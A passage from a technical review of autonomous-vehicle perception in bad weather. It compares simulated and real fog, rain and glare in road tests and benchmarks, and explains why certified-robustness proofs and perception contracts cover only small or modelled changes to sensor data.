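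The street was 450 m long, with three curves, no lane markings and parked cars that partly blocked the lane. There were 745 runs in all: 298 in each of the first two stages, 119 in the road tests and 30 in a final experiment on retraining.

The limit on processing time ruled out some of the most relevant weather. Simulating fog took 288 milliseconds per camera image and simulating rain took 40, so the researchers used neither in the on-road camera tests. Two of the detailed lidar snow models took more than 20 seconds per scan. The researchers wrote simpler lidar simulations of fog, rain and snow that ran in a few milliseconds.

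The table compares results on recordings with results on the road. The middle column gives the mean squared steering error, in radians squared, for the camera, and the share of original detections that remained for lidar. Both are averages over all corruption strengths.

| Corruption | On recordings | On the road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera: snowflakes | 2.66 | Completed the route only at the weakest of five settings |
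| Camera: sun glare | 1.27 | Steered too little in a bend at the three strongest settings |
| Camera: raindrops | 0.80 | Completed it at the strongest setting |
| Camera: JPEG compression | 0.35 | Steered too much at the three strongest settings |
| Camera: pixelation | 0.10 | Steered too much at the strongest setting |
| Lidar: narrower field of view | 38% | Completed it only at the weakest of three settings |
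| Lidar: points removed, version A | 74% | Completed it at the strongest setting |
| Lidar: points removed, version B | 97% | Collision at the two strongest settings |
| Lidar: simplified fog | 77% | Collision at every setting |
| Lidar: noise on vehicles only | 97% | Collision at every setting |

### Why small camera errors caused failures

Averages hide brief, large steering errors. Altering the white balance produced a mean squared error of at most 0.03, but the steering command was once wrong by 1.07 radians, about a sixth of a turn of the wheel. In a recording of 3,840 images, one such error adds only 0.0003 to the mean squared error. Almost every camera corruption caused at least one error that large, and 17 caused an error of more than half a turn.

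Squaring the errors also removes their direction. A network that alternates between steering slightly too far left and slightly too far right makes the car wobble along the lane, but it can have the same mean squared error as one that always steers slightly too far left and makes the car drift out of the lane.

On the road, errors also affect later images. If a bad command leaves the car pointing three degrees off course at 20 km/h, the car moves sideways by about 0.9 m in three seconds, enough to reach a parked car on this street. The camera then sees the road from a position that was rare in training, so the next command may be worse. In a recording, the next image comes from the original path whatever the network does, so the error can't build up.

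Results on recordings were still of some use. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.56 between steering error on recordings and failure on the road. But none of the five camera tests that looked worst on recordings were among the five that the researchers ranked worst on the road. This mismatch matters less than it seems to, because each setting had roughly one run on the road, so dozens of settings tied for worst and the choice of five among them was partly arbitrary.

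### Why lost lidar detections predicted failure poorly

For lidar, the correlation between lost detections and failure on the road was only 0.40. One reason is that the share of detections kept doesn't show when the losses happen. The lidar data arrived five times a second, and the car moved 1.1 m between scans. If a parked car vanishes from five scans in a row, the Passat travels 5.6 m, more than its own length, without detecting it. The same number of losses spread over the drive might do no harm. During the road tests, the researchers saw vehicles briefly vanish from the detections and reappear, and they suggest that this kept the planner from settling on a path.

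The measure also leaves out false objects. It counts only the share of original detections that remain, so a corruption that adds stray points can score 97% while creating false obstacles. A planner that swerves around a false obstacle can hit a real one. The study doesn't report how often this happened, but it would help explain why added noise often caused failures while some large losses of points did not.

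In a separate measure from the road tests, the lidar system detected at least 94% of vehicles within 5 m in every group of runs measured. This result looks reassuring only because the researchers excluded runs in which the car did not complete the route, which leaves out the collisions that the measure should help to explain.

Some of the mismatch may be due to chance. The two versions of point removal in the table are similar corruptions, yet the one that was milder on recordings led to collisions and the harsher one didn't. Each setting was run only once, so a slightly different starting position could have changed either result. Such random variation lowers a correlation even when the underlying link is strong.

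### Retraining for real rain and glare

Lambertenghi and colleagues then retrained the camera network, adding one copy of each training image altered with a randomly chosen corruption and strength. This time they drove both versions of the network in real conditions, three times each over the full route.

| Real condition | Original network | Retrained network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 3 of 3 completed | 3 of 3 completed |
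| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In glare, every run with the original network ended in a collision, two of them within the first 14% of the route. The retrained network stayed closer to the reference path than the original did in every condition, including normal weather.

In bad conditions, the retrained network completed 12 of 12 runs and the original network completed one of 12, a difference too large to be luck. The result for any single condition is much less certain. A network that completes the route in glare only 37% of the time would still complete three runs out of three about 5% of the time. The retrained network also had twice as many training images. Because it improved in normal weather too, some of the benefit may come from the extra training and not from practice with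 simulated weather. A third network, trained on the same number of additional ordinary images, would have separated the effect of extra training from that of simulated weather.

The systems and test conditions limit how far the study applies to commercial cars. DAVE-2 steers from each image alone, without using earlier images or a list of objects, so a single bad image can turn the wheel sharply. Modern systems usually smooth their commands over time. The lidar system grouped points by simple geometry, whereas most current systems use learned detectors. Neither DAVE-2 nor the lidar system combined sensors. The researchers tested one car on one street at 20 km/h, and the camera network had learned to drive on the same street in a different season.

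These limits affect the failure rates more than they affect the main finding. A better system would probably fail less often, but its errors would still change what it perceives next, and an average over a recording would still not show when those errors happened.

### How well simulated weather stands in for real weather

Simulated weather works fairly well for comparing models and adding variety to training data, but it is much less reliable for predicting how a particular car will perform in specific foggy conditions.

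*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether synthetic corruptions can stand in for real weather when comparing models. It scored many models that label every pixel of a street image, using real weather images from the ACDC dataset and 15 standard image corruptions. The table gives the correlation between the two sets of scores.

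| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all 15 | All ACDC weather | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The average correlation of 0.76 supports using such benchmarks for a first selection, as Agnihotri and colleagues argue. However, better models tend to do better on everything, which alone would produce some correlation. The results for fog and night are more worrying, because a driving system must handle both. Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. None of the 15 corruptions simulates rain or sun glare.

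Developers shouldn't assume that a realistic simulated image affects a detector the same way real weather does. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) used a vision-language model to judge the realism of edited images. The model accepted only 3% to 19% of the rain and snow images made with fixed rules, but 82% to 93% of those made with generative AI. Fog was the easiest condition to imitate. Agnihotri and colleagues, however, found that rule-based snow predicted real-world performance well and rule-based fog predicted it badly. The two studies used different software, so their results don't strictly contradict each other.

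There is also no common scale for the strength of simulated weather. In the Munich study, three models of lidar fog left 77%, 88% and 95% of detections on average. Two snow models from the same software library left 35% and 96%. A claim that a system "handles snow" in simulation therefore means little unless the tester specifies the snow model and its setting. Panwar and colleagues partly avoid this problem by tying each fog level to a visibility in metres, but they still advise checking results from their simulated scenes against real measurements.

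The Munich road tests allow a rare direct comparison between simulated and real raindrops. The original camera network completed its route with simulated raindrops at the strongest setting, but failed all three runs with real raindrops, after covering 35% to 61% of the route. The test with real raindrops used a longer route on another day, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, anyone relying on the simulated test would have judged the network safe in conditions where it failed.

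Evidence on training with simulated or corrupted images is mixed. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), detectors trained only on simulated fog did slightly worse in real fog than a detector trained on clear images. But in Munich, a network trained with simple and often unrealistic corruptions improved greatly in real rain and glare. This may be because its training data included clear images and dozens of different corruptions, so it couldn't overfit to one kind of simulated fog. It also had more room to improve, since the original version had failed almost every run in bad conditions, whereas the detectors that Mahin and colleagues trained on clear days performed almost as well in ACDC's fog as in clear weather.

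## Theory: what certified perception proves, and why field failures fall outside it

Tests can only sample the conditions a car will meet, so research on certified perception aims to cover a whole range of conditions by proof. A certificate is a proof that a model's output has a stated property for every input in a specified set. Most of these proofs cover very small changes to an image. Glare and fog change an image far more, and in several of the crashes described above, the software failed even though its sensor data was not degraded.

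### The standard guarantee

Write a camera image as a list of numbers *x*, one for each pixel and colour, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual certificate then has this form:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖p ≤ ε, the output for x′ keeps the stated property.

For a classifier, the property is normally that the top-scoring label stays the same. The images x′ that meet the condition form an ℓp ball of radius ε around *x*. Researchers mostly use three ways of measuring the distance:

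- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. Ordinary digital images have 256 brightness levels, so a radius of 8/255 lets every number move by up to eight levels.
- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs.

The margin is the score of the correct label minus that of its closest rival. To prove the guarantee, software looks for the smallest margin in the ball. If it is above zero, every input in the ball gets the correct label. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so the computing time can become impractically long for large networks. Most tools therefore start by computing a lower bound on the minimum. A positive bound proves the guarantee, but a negative one is inconclusive because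 the true minimum may still be above zero.

### Interval bounds on a tiny network

Interval bound propagation, a method from 2018, replaces each number with a range and carries the ranges through the network layer by layer. Take an invented image of two pixels, a road pixel with brightness x₁ = 0.6 and a darker truck pixel with brightness x₂ = 0.4. The network computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.8)

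m = 2h₁ − h₂

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The network reports a truck if *m* is above zero.

| Quantity | Original image | Range for ε = 0.03 | Range for ε = 0.04 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.57 to 0.63 | 0.56 to 0.64 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.37 to 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.44 |
| h₁ | 0.2 | 0.14 to 0.26 | 0.12 to 0.28 |
| h₂ | 0.2 | 0.14 to 0.26 | 0.12 to 0.28 |
| m | 0.2 | 0.02 to 0.38 | −0.04 to 0.44 |

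At ε = 0.03 the lower bound on *m* is 2 × 0.14 − 0.26 = 0.02, so no change of that size can make the network miss the truck. At ε = 0.04 the bound is negative and the proof fails, but the network is still safe because the true minimum of *m* is 0.04. The bound is too low because it combines the smallest h₁, which needs a dark road pixel, with the largest h₂, which needs the same pixel to be bright. Interval bounds certify this network up to about 8.5/255, but it is safe up to almost 12.75/255.

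This slack grows with network depth, so researchers train networks to keep the ranges narrow. The table gives results from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026). CIFAR-10 is a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has somewhat larger pictures and more classes.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and certified |
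| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 40.1% | 28.2% |

SortNet, a specialised design, does better at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, with 40.4%. Plain interval training, an idea from 2018, reaches 35.3% with modern tuning, only half a percentage point below the new method. Kaulen and colleagues retuned several methods and also found that recent progress was smaller than earlier papers had suggested, especially at larger radii.

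### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, which dates from 2019, works with larger networks because it never looks inside them. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and returns the label that wins the most votes. As *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains, a small shift of the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it barely changes the vote. If the winning label has a share *p* of the votes, and *p* is above one half, the result cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

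R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25, a share of 84% gives a radius of about 0.25, and 99% gives 0.58.

Software can only estimate *p* from samples, and the estimate has to be cautious, which caps the radius. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (November 2026) takes 10,000 samples per image and allows a 0.1% chance of error. At σ = 0.25, even a unanimous vote then certifies a radius of only about 0.8. Ten times as many samples would raise that to 0.95. More noise would raise it further but would also hide more of the image. The paper reports certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 and trains its interval-based network for a radius of 8/255, so these radii are still in use.

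Smoothing is also slow. Certifying 50,000 images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, according to *RRISE* (2026). That is more than 108 seconds per image, and a car at 45 mph travels over 2 km in that time. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a faster method and reports certifying 81% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ1 radius of 3, compared with 29% for the best earlier method it lists. But the new method passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network, so its results may depend on the quality of that approximation.

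### Certificates for object detectors

A car needs to know where an object is as well as what it is. *Detection as Regression* (2020), an early paper on certified detection, uses a variant of smoothing that takes the median position of each box edge instead of a vote. The proof gives a limit on how far each edge can move. Software then finds the worst box within those limits and measures its overlap with the true box by intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The certificate holds if this IoU is above a threshold such as 0.5.

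Distant objects are harder to certify by this measure, although a fast car most needs reliable detection at long range. Suppose the proof allows each edge to move by five pixels and the original prediction is perfect. For a truck that appears 100 pixels wide and high, the worst box measures 90 by 90 and has an IoU of 0.81. If the truck is farther away and appears 20 pixels wide and high, the worst box measures 10 by 10 and the IoU falls to 0.25.

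Interval methods have not yet been extended to the detectors that cars use. *VerifIoU* (2024) propagates interval bounds through the IoU calculation for a detector that finds one object, an airport runway. It leaves YOLO detectors, several of which appear in the weather experiments, to future work. It also leaves open the distance at which a detection should be stable. *LipSSD* (2026) still describes formal verification as inapplicable to large detectors and datasets, and median smoothing as hard to use when detection must be fast.

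### From images to repeated decisions

Driving is a closed loop, and the theory of closed loops comes from reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, software uses rewards to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. The standard model is a Markov decision process. In a state *s*, the software takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on *s* and the action.

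Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added an adversary that changes what the policy observes but not the world itself. In their state-adversarial decision process, the policy acts on a state from a permitted set B(*s*), while the world evolves from the true state *s*. For example, a car with a faulty position reading may steer into a wall. The definition allows any set B(*s*), though the experiments use an ℓ∞ ball.

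Zhang and colleagues proved that the adversary can reduce a policy's expected total reward by at most αD. Here *D* is the largest difference the adversary can cause in the policy's action probabilities, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap, and

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest reward per step)

The discount factor γ sets the weight given to later rewards. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is about 19,800, but a policy can't lose more than 100 in total. The bound is therefore useful only when *D* is below about 0.5%. For a policy that always picks its single best action, *D* is either 0 or 1, so the bound helps only if the adversary can't change any action.

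Per-step action certificates aim to prove that no perturbation within a set bound can change an agent's action at a given step. In 2020 experiments on Atari video games by Zhang and colleagues, with an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, the best method certified every action in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in Bank Heist and 47.5% in Road Runner. Even at 98.4%, the chance of certifying 100 steps in a row would be only 20% if steps were certified independently. Zhang and colleagues concluded that guaranteeing a total reward was impossible for most tasks.

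Two groups found a way around this in 2021 by smoothing the policy with noise and putting a bound on the reward from the whole run. For Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, the adversary can make an ℓ2 change of up to ε at each of *H* steps. Their simplest bound on the expected reward is

(average reward under noise) − Lε√H

where *L* is 0.8 times the range of possible rewards, divided by σ. Take a reward between 0 and 1, σ = 0.25 and 100 steps. Even a policy that always earned the full reward would have no guarantee left at ε = 0.031, and a run four times as long would halve that figure. Wu and colleagues also derived tighter bounds, one of which searches through the actions an adversary could cause.

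Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, gave the adversary one ℓ2 budget *B* for the whole run, to spend as it likes. If the smoothed policy reaches a target reward with probability *p*, then under attack it still does so with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

A policy that succeeds 99% of the time still has at least a 91% chance of success when *B* equals σ, 63% at 2σ and 25% at 3σ. The proof holds even if some actions change, which suits a game like Pong, where moves matter little while the ball is far away. But Kumar and colleagues found that their certificates did not scale to longer games.

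Later work refined these bounds without making them much larger. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses optimisation to bound the average reward directly. In *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025), Wang, Moore and colleagues trained policies to have larger certified radii and as much as doubled the guaranteed reward in some tests. In Atari games, their gains appear at budgets of up to about 0.4 for a whole game, on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. They also tested policies on a simulated highway, but the policy receives the movements of nearby cars as numbers, so the test assumes that perception has already succeeded.

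A system can also earn a high average reward despite rare disasters. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) therefore certifies a measure that penalises variation in the reward as well as a low average. The paper tests the method on a simulated moon landing, a pole-balancing task and a machine-maintenance problem.

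These certificates apply to the smoothed policy, which may not be the one deployed. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), a study of several agents finding routes at once, the largest average certified radius is 0.207. Without any attack, smoothing cut the success rate to about 65%, so the researchers deployed the unsmoothed policy and used the certificate only as a check on training.

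### How large glare and fog are

A one-megapixel colour image contains three million numbers. Suppose low sun raises 5% of the pixels by 0.6 in all three colours, for example from 0.4 to full brightness. That changes 150,000 numbers. The ℓ∞ size is 0.6, or 153/255, and the ℓ2 size is

√(150,000 × 0.6²) ≈ 232

The ℓ1 size is 90,000.

Fog moves each pixel's clear-weather value *x* towards the fog's brightness *A*. By the contrast formula given earlier, the change is (1 − t)(A − x), where *t* is the share of contrast left. For a truck 50 m away in fog with 100 m visibility, *t* is 0.22. If the truck has a brightness of 0.2 and the fog 0.8, each truck pixel changes by 0.47, or 119/255. The ℓ2 size of the change depends on the whole scene, but it would be about 540 if *t* were 0.22 everywhere and the typical brightness gap between scene and fog were 0.4.

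| Change | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical certified radius | 8/255 | 0.25 |
| Glare on 5% of the image | 153/255 | 232 |
| Fog with 100 m visibility | at least 119/255 | about 540 |

The glare is 19 times the typical ℓ∞ radius and more than 900 times the ℓ2 radius. The ℓ2 comparison overstates the gap for smoothing, because that radius comes from CIFAR-10 images, which have only 3,072 numbers each. On one of those images, the same glare has an ℓ2 size of 7.4, still 30 times the radius. On a single Atari frame, its ℓ2 size would be about 11, or 28 times the budget of 0.4 for a whole game.

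An 8/255 certificate covers some haze. When the dark truck is 50 m away, the certificate covers haze with visibility above about 2.8 km, but meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1 km. In fog with 100 m visibility, it covers the truck only within 1.8 m of the camera.

The certified balls can't be made large enough to cover the glare. A plain grey image with every pixel value at 0.5 lies within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5 of every possible image. If a classifier had certificates of that radius for both a truck and an empty road, it would have to give the grey image both labels. The limit is lower for faint objects. If a pedestrian in dark clothes differs from the background by 0.1, the images with and without the pedestrian can't both have a certified radius of 0.05 (12.75/255) or more, and the glare is 12 times that size.

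However, a change outside the ball need not cause an error. The uncertified detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested scored almost as well in real fog as on clear days. The size comparison shows only that the proofs do not apply to glare and fog, not how well a particular detector performs in them.

### Natural changes have structure

Fog may alter three million pixel values in an image, but its density, its brightness and the distances in the scene determine nearly all of the changes. An ℓ∞ ball lets every value change independently, up to a fixed limit. Most of the images it contains therefore show speckle that no weather would produce, and it excludes all but the lightest haze. Glare also has structure. In the car's video from Rimrock, the sun hid the road, but a slowing vehicle in the next lane remained visible.

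This criticism applies to the balls that most papers use, but not to certificates in general. The set B(*s*) in the state-adversarial model could contain foggy versions of a scene, and *COMMIT* (2024) certifies multi-sensor fusion systems against physically meaningful changes.

### When the signal is gone, a constant answer is wrong

Under the standard certificate, a model passes if it gives the same answer before and after a change to the image. If the sun saturates every pixel on a truck, the image may be identical to one of an empty road in the same glare. Software then can't tell the two scenes apart from the image alone, so a model that reports the truck in one must also report it in the other. The right output is that the road is no longer visible, which differs from the correct answer before the glare. In the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software gave no such warning or gave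 it just before impact.

The tiny network can be stable but wrong. If glare raises both pixels to 1, leaving the image blank, then h₁ is 0, h₂ is 1.2 and *m* is −1.2, so the network reports no truck. Interval bounds certify that wrong answer for any ε below 0.2, six times the radius they could certify for the right answer in clear light.

Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with three states and an adversary that can swap any of them. The best ordinary policy scores 100 without the adversary and 0 with it. A policy that picks actions at random scores 50 either way, because it ignores its observations.

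Researchers could certify a more useful property, for example, that the system never reports a clear road when the image is saturated. Smoothed classifiers can already abstain, but they do so when the vote is close, and a blank white image may produce a unanimous vote.

### Errors last from one frame to the next

A certificate for one image covers only that image, but on the street in Munich a wrong steering command also changed the images that followed. Software can also carry an error forward internally, as in Tempe, where it discarded the evidence of the pedestrian's movement each time it gave her a new label.

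Reward certificates answer part of this objection because they account for the consequences of a policy's own mistakes. But glare can last for many frames, and three seconds of it at 30 frames a second would have a total ℓ2 size of about 2,200, nearly ten times that of a single frame. These certificates also need many trial runs. Wang and colleagues used 10,000 for each certification, which is easy in a video game but impractical on a public road. A simulator could supply the runs, but the proof would then apply only to the simulated road.

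### An object misread with no perturbation

A model can misjudge an unfamiliar object even when nothing disturbs the image (ε = 0). A certificate around that image would prove only that small changes to the image don't correct the error. In Phoenix, a Waymo car misjudged the motion of a towed pickup and hit it, and minutes later a second Waymo car made the same error and hit the same truck.

Certified accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because it is measured on test images whose correct labels are already known. On the road, the software has no correct label to check its output against. A certified accuracy of 65% on CIFAR-10 gives no guarantee for an object outside that dataset's ten classes. The same limit applies to every radius and norm, and to structured perturbation sets such as fog, as long as the proof starts from the model's own prediction for the scene.

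### A stable label and an unsafe path

Labeling a scene correctly and stably is only the first part of the driving task. In San Antonio, Waymo's software detected water that might be impassable, and the car slowed down but still drove in. A proof that the label "flood" would stay the same under any small change to the image would not have changed the car's plan.

Reward certificates also cover actions and their results, but they depend on the reward a developer chooses. If the reward penalizes entering a flooded lane only as a minor delay, a policy can have a high guaranteed score and still enter the water every time.

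### The case for small balls

Small balls are mathematically tractable. An ℓ∞ ball is a range for each number, which interval arithmetic can handle directly, and an ℓ2 ball suits Gaussian noise, which spreads equally in all directions. Describing every possible pattern of sunlight on a windscreen is much harder, and a proof based on a bad description of glare could be less useful than a proof about a ball.

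Certificates also cover the worst case. At a radius of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, so the ball contains more images than any test could try. A test that finds no error is therefore weak evidence that none exists. As *RRISE* points out, the guarantee holds whatever the source of the change, so it covers electronic noise as well as tampering, provided the total change fits inside the ball.

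Worst cases matter most in deliberate attacks, because an attacker looks for them. In the 2020 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, an ordinary Pong-playing agent won every point in normal play but lost every point when the researchers changed the pixels by at most 1/255. Their best-trained agent still won every point under attack, with every action certified. Other attacks make large changes to a small area, for example with a sticker. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) certifies detection against patches of this kind that hide objects.

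Training for small balls can also improve performance in normal conditions. In one simulated walking task with no attack, Zhang and colleagues' method raised the average reward from about 5,270 to 6,620. But such training can make performance worse. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Melis and colleagues' certified network labelled 54% of unaltered images correctly. A network of the same design, which they trained to resist attacks but could not certify, labelled 74% correctly. A car could be less safe overall if protection against rare tampering made it misread more ordinary scenes.

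The defence therefore addresses the objection that small ℓp balls are arbitrary or useless. Melis and colleagues cite autonomous driving as a reason to study them, which is reasonable for tampering and sensor noise. But this does not justify treating an ℓp certificate as evidence that a car can handle low sun, a towed truck or a flooded road.

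## Ways to narrow the gap: broader certificates, self-monitoring, extra sensors and weather limits

A certificate for a small ℓp ball doesn't cover thick fog, glare or an object that the software misreads from the start. Researchers and companies have tried extending certificates to natural changes such as haze, adding software that detects perception failures, fitting sensors that fail in different conditions, and keeping cars out of weather they can't handle.

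### Proofs over haze and darkness

Haze can be written as a change with a single unknown:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

Here *x* is the clear pixel value, *C* is the haze colour, and ε ranges from 0 for clear air to 1 for solid colour. This is the fog formula for a scene where everything is at the same distance. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses the formula with a proof tool that can check every haze level up to a chosen maximum at once.

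They ran the proofs on two small networks that read German speed-limit signs, using 30 images of one sign. On one image, the first network kept the right label up to a haze level of ε = 0.62. For a sign 50 m away, that corresponds to fog with a visibility of about 150 m. The same network tolerated an ℓ∞ change of about 0.002, or half a brightness level. On that image, the second network tolerated an ℓ∞ change three times as large but less haze, so a developer who chose by ℓ∞ radius would have picked the worse network for fog.

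On all 30 images, ordinary tests at separate haze levels gave the same limits as the proofs. The proofs therefore found no new failures, but they did rule out failures between the tested levels. Paterson and colleagues also wrote formulas for contrast and blur, but they used those only in tests, not in proofs.

Their tests also show that a network can seem robust without recognising the sign. Two larger networks lost almost no accuracy on 50 km/h signs as the haze thickened, because they labelled even a blank, haze-coloured image "50 km/h".

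A weather formula may also affect a network differently from the weather it describes. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, tried the standard fog formula in a driving simulator. The formula's images looked fairly similar to the simulator's own fog, but a steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's version. The researchers therefore rendered each view of the road twice, once clear and once in full fog, night or low sun, and calculated how far any blend of the two images could shift the steering.

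To set a limit, they used the fact that a steering error Δδ held for *T* seconds moves a car sideways by about

v²T²Δδ/(2L)

where *v* is the speed and *L* is the distance between the axles. At 20 mph, with *T* = 1.85 seconds and *L* = 3 m, an error of 0.84 degrees uses up the 0.67 m between the car and the edge of its lane.

On a simulated highway, the calculations matched the test drives in all six combinations of network and bad condition. On a second road, a network trained only in clear conditions shifted its steering by 0.69 times the limit in full fog, but by 1.01 times the limit at 41% of full fog. In low sun, the shift was 0.37 times the limit at full strength and 1.87 times at 60%, so a developer who checked only full strength would have passed the network in both conditions.

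Ghalan and colleagues think these middle strengths explain why the network left its lane on every lap. But the laps used full-strength fog and low sun, where the calculated shift was within the limit. Something else must have contributed, perhaps errors that built up after the car drifted off its path.

The certificate also limits only the average shift over a whole lap, so it can allow large shifts at a few points. On the second road, a shift of ten times the limit at two of the 133 points would add only 15% of the limit to the average, but could take the car out of its lane. Ghalan and colleagues chose the average because a limit on the worst single image rejected networks that drove well. In their simulator, "low sun" means a road in deep shadow, and they leave glare, rain and dust to future work.

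### Sets of images learned from data

Some changes, such as a shift in lighting, have no simple formula. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, trained a generator on pairs of images of the same scene, one of them altered. The generator takes an original image and a short list of numbers, *z*, and produces an altered version. Limiting the ℓ2 norm of *z* defines a set of altered images, and methods built for ℓ2 balls, including randomized smoothing, can then work on *z* instead of the pixels.

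They tried this on about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 kinds of lighting. A network that labels materials in an image scored 35.4% under the worst lighting that an attack could find in the largest set, compared with 27.1% for a network trained directly on the photographs. Both scores measure resistance to one attack and are not proofs of robustness.

A carmaker would need pairs of images that differ only in the weather, which are hard to get on a real road. Ghalan and colleagues decided against using the ACDC dataset for this reason.

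Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, covered a whole journey instead of one image. They studied an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, steered by a network that receives an 8-by-16-pixel image. They trained a generator to draw the runway for any sideways position and heading, with two more inputs for variations such as the position of the centre-line dashes. The combined generator and steering network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

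The researchers divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they calculated the full range of steering commands and traced which cells the aircraft could reach next. Starting anywhere on the runway with a heading within 10 degrees of straight, the aircraft always ended up near the centre line within 16 seconds.

The guarantee applies only to images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues checked how closely it could reproduce its training images, but those came from 200 m of one runway in a flight simulator. The researchers left other weather and times of day to future work. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there was still no established way to mathematically describe the range of real images a system might encounter.

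### Perception contracts

A perception contract limits the error in perception's output, which avoids having to describe the images themselves. The whole system is safe if perception's error stays within the limit in the stated conditions (conformance) and the controller keeps the vehicle safe for every error within that limit (correctness). *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) gave an early guarantee of this kind for a camera-based system.

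Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, or about 45 mph, reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. To stop, it needs

20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 7) ≈ 39 m

If the contract limits the distance error to 5 m, a stopped truck may be up to 5 m closer than measured. The controller must therefore brake when the measured distance falls to 44 m, so that the car stops in time for any error within that limit.

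Now suppose fog makes perception overestimate the distance by 15 m. The measured distance falls to 44 m when the truck is only 29 m away, and the car hits it at about 26 mph. The proof is valid, but its assumption about perception was false. If the software misses the truck completely, the limit has no measurement to apply to.

Researchers usually check conformance by sampling. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, did this for a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. They wanted to know how often the error limit holds, to within one percentage point and with a 0.1% chance of being wrong. That takes

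ln(1,000)/(2 × 0.01²) ≈ 34,500 samples

The limit was meant to hold at least 90% of the time. It held for 92.4% of the samples and for 98.6% of the images in simulated landings. If failures were independent, a limit that holds for 98.6% of images would hold for 30 in a row only about two-thirds of the time.

The method also identified unsafe lighting conditions. In one range, the general brightness was close to normal, but glare made the runway too bright for the software to find its reference points. The researchers ran ten simulations in conditions that the method had excluded, and the aircraft violated the safety requirement in eight.

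*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) applied the same idea while a simulated car was driving. For each measurement, the software estimates which true positions could have produced it and acts on the most dangerous one. Without this correction, a camera-based cruise control crashed or left its lane in 45 of 54 scenarios, all 45 in fog and rain. The correction prevented 33 of the 45 failures and made those trips only 2.8% longer on average.

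In the other 12 scenarios, the true position was sometimes outside the estimated set. The correction worked in all nine scenarios in the mildest bad weather but in only five of nine in the heaviest. The steering method also mattered. One controller stayed safe in all 15 of its bad-weather scenarios, while another did so in only six, although both used the same perception software.

Other work also depends on the error limit. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) landed a real drone safely with a learned error set, while a controller without one failed. But their set contains the true value only "with high probability". *VISION-SLS* (2026) offers a hard safety guarantee if its error bound is valid.

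A test team therefore has to check the limit in real fog. It could park a truck at surveyed distances, or fit both the truck and the test car with precise satellite positioning. Lidar would be a poor reference because it loses range in the same fog. A camera records 34,500 images in about 20 minutes, but successive images of one fog bank aren't independent samples because they are nearly identical. The team would need to test in many fogs, on many roads and with many kinds of obstacle, and repeat the work when the perception software changed. A customer's car can't make this check because it has no true distance to compare with its measurements.

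### Monitors that check perception while the car drives

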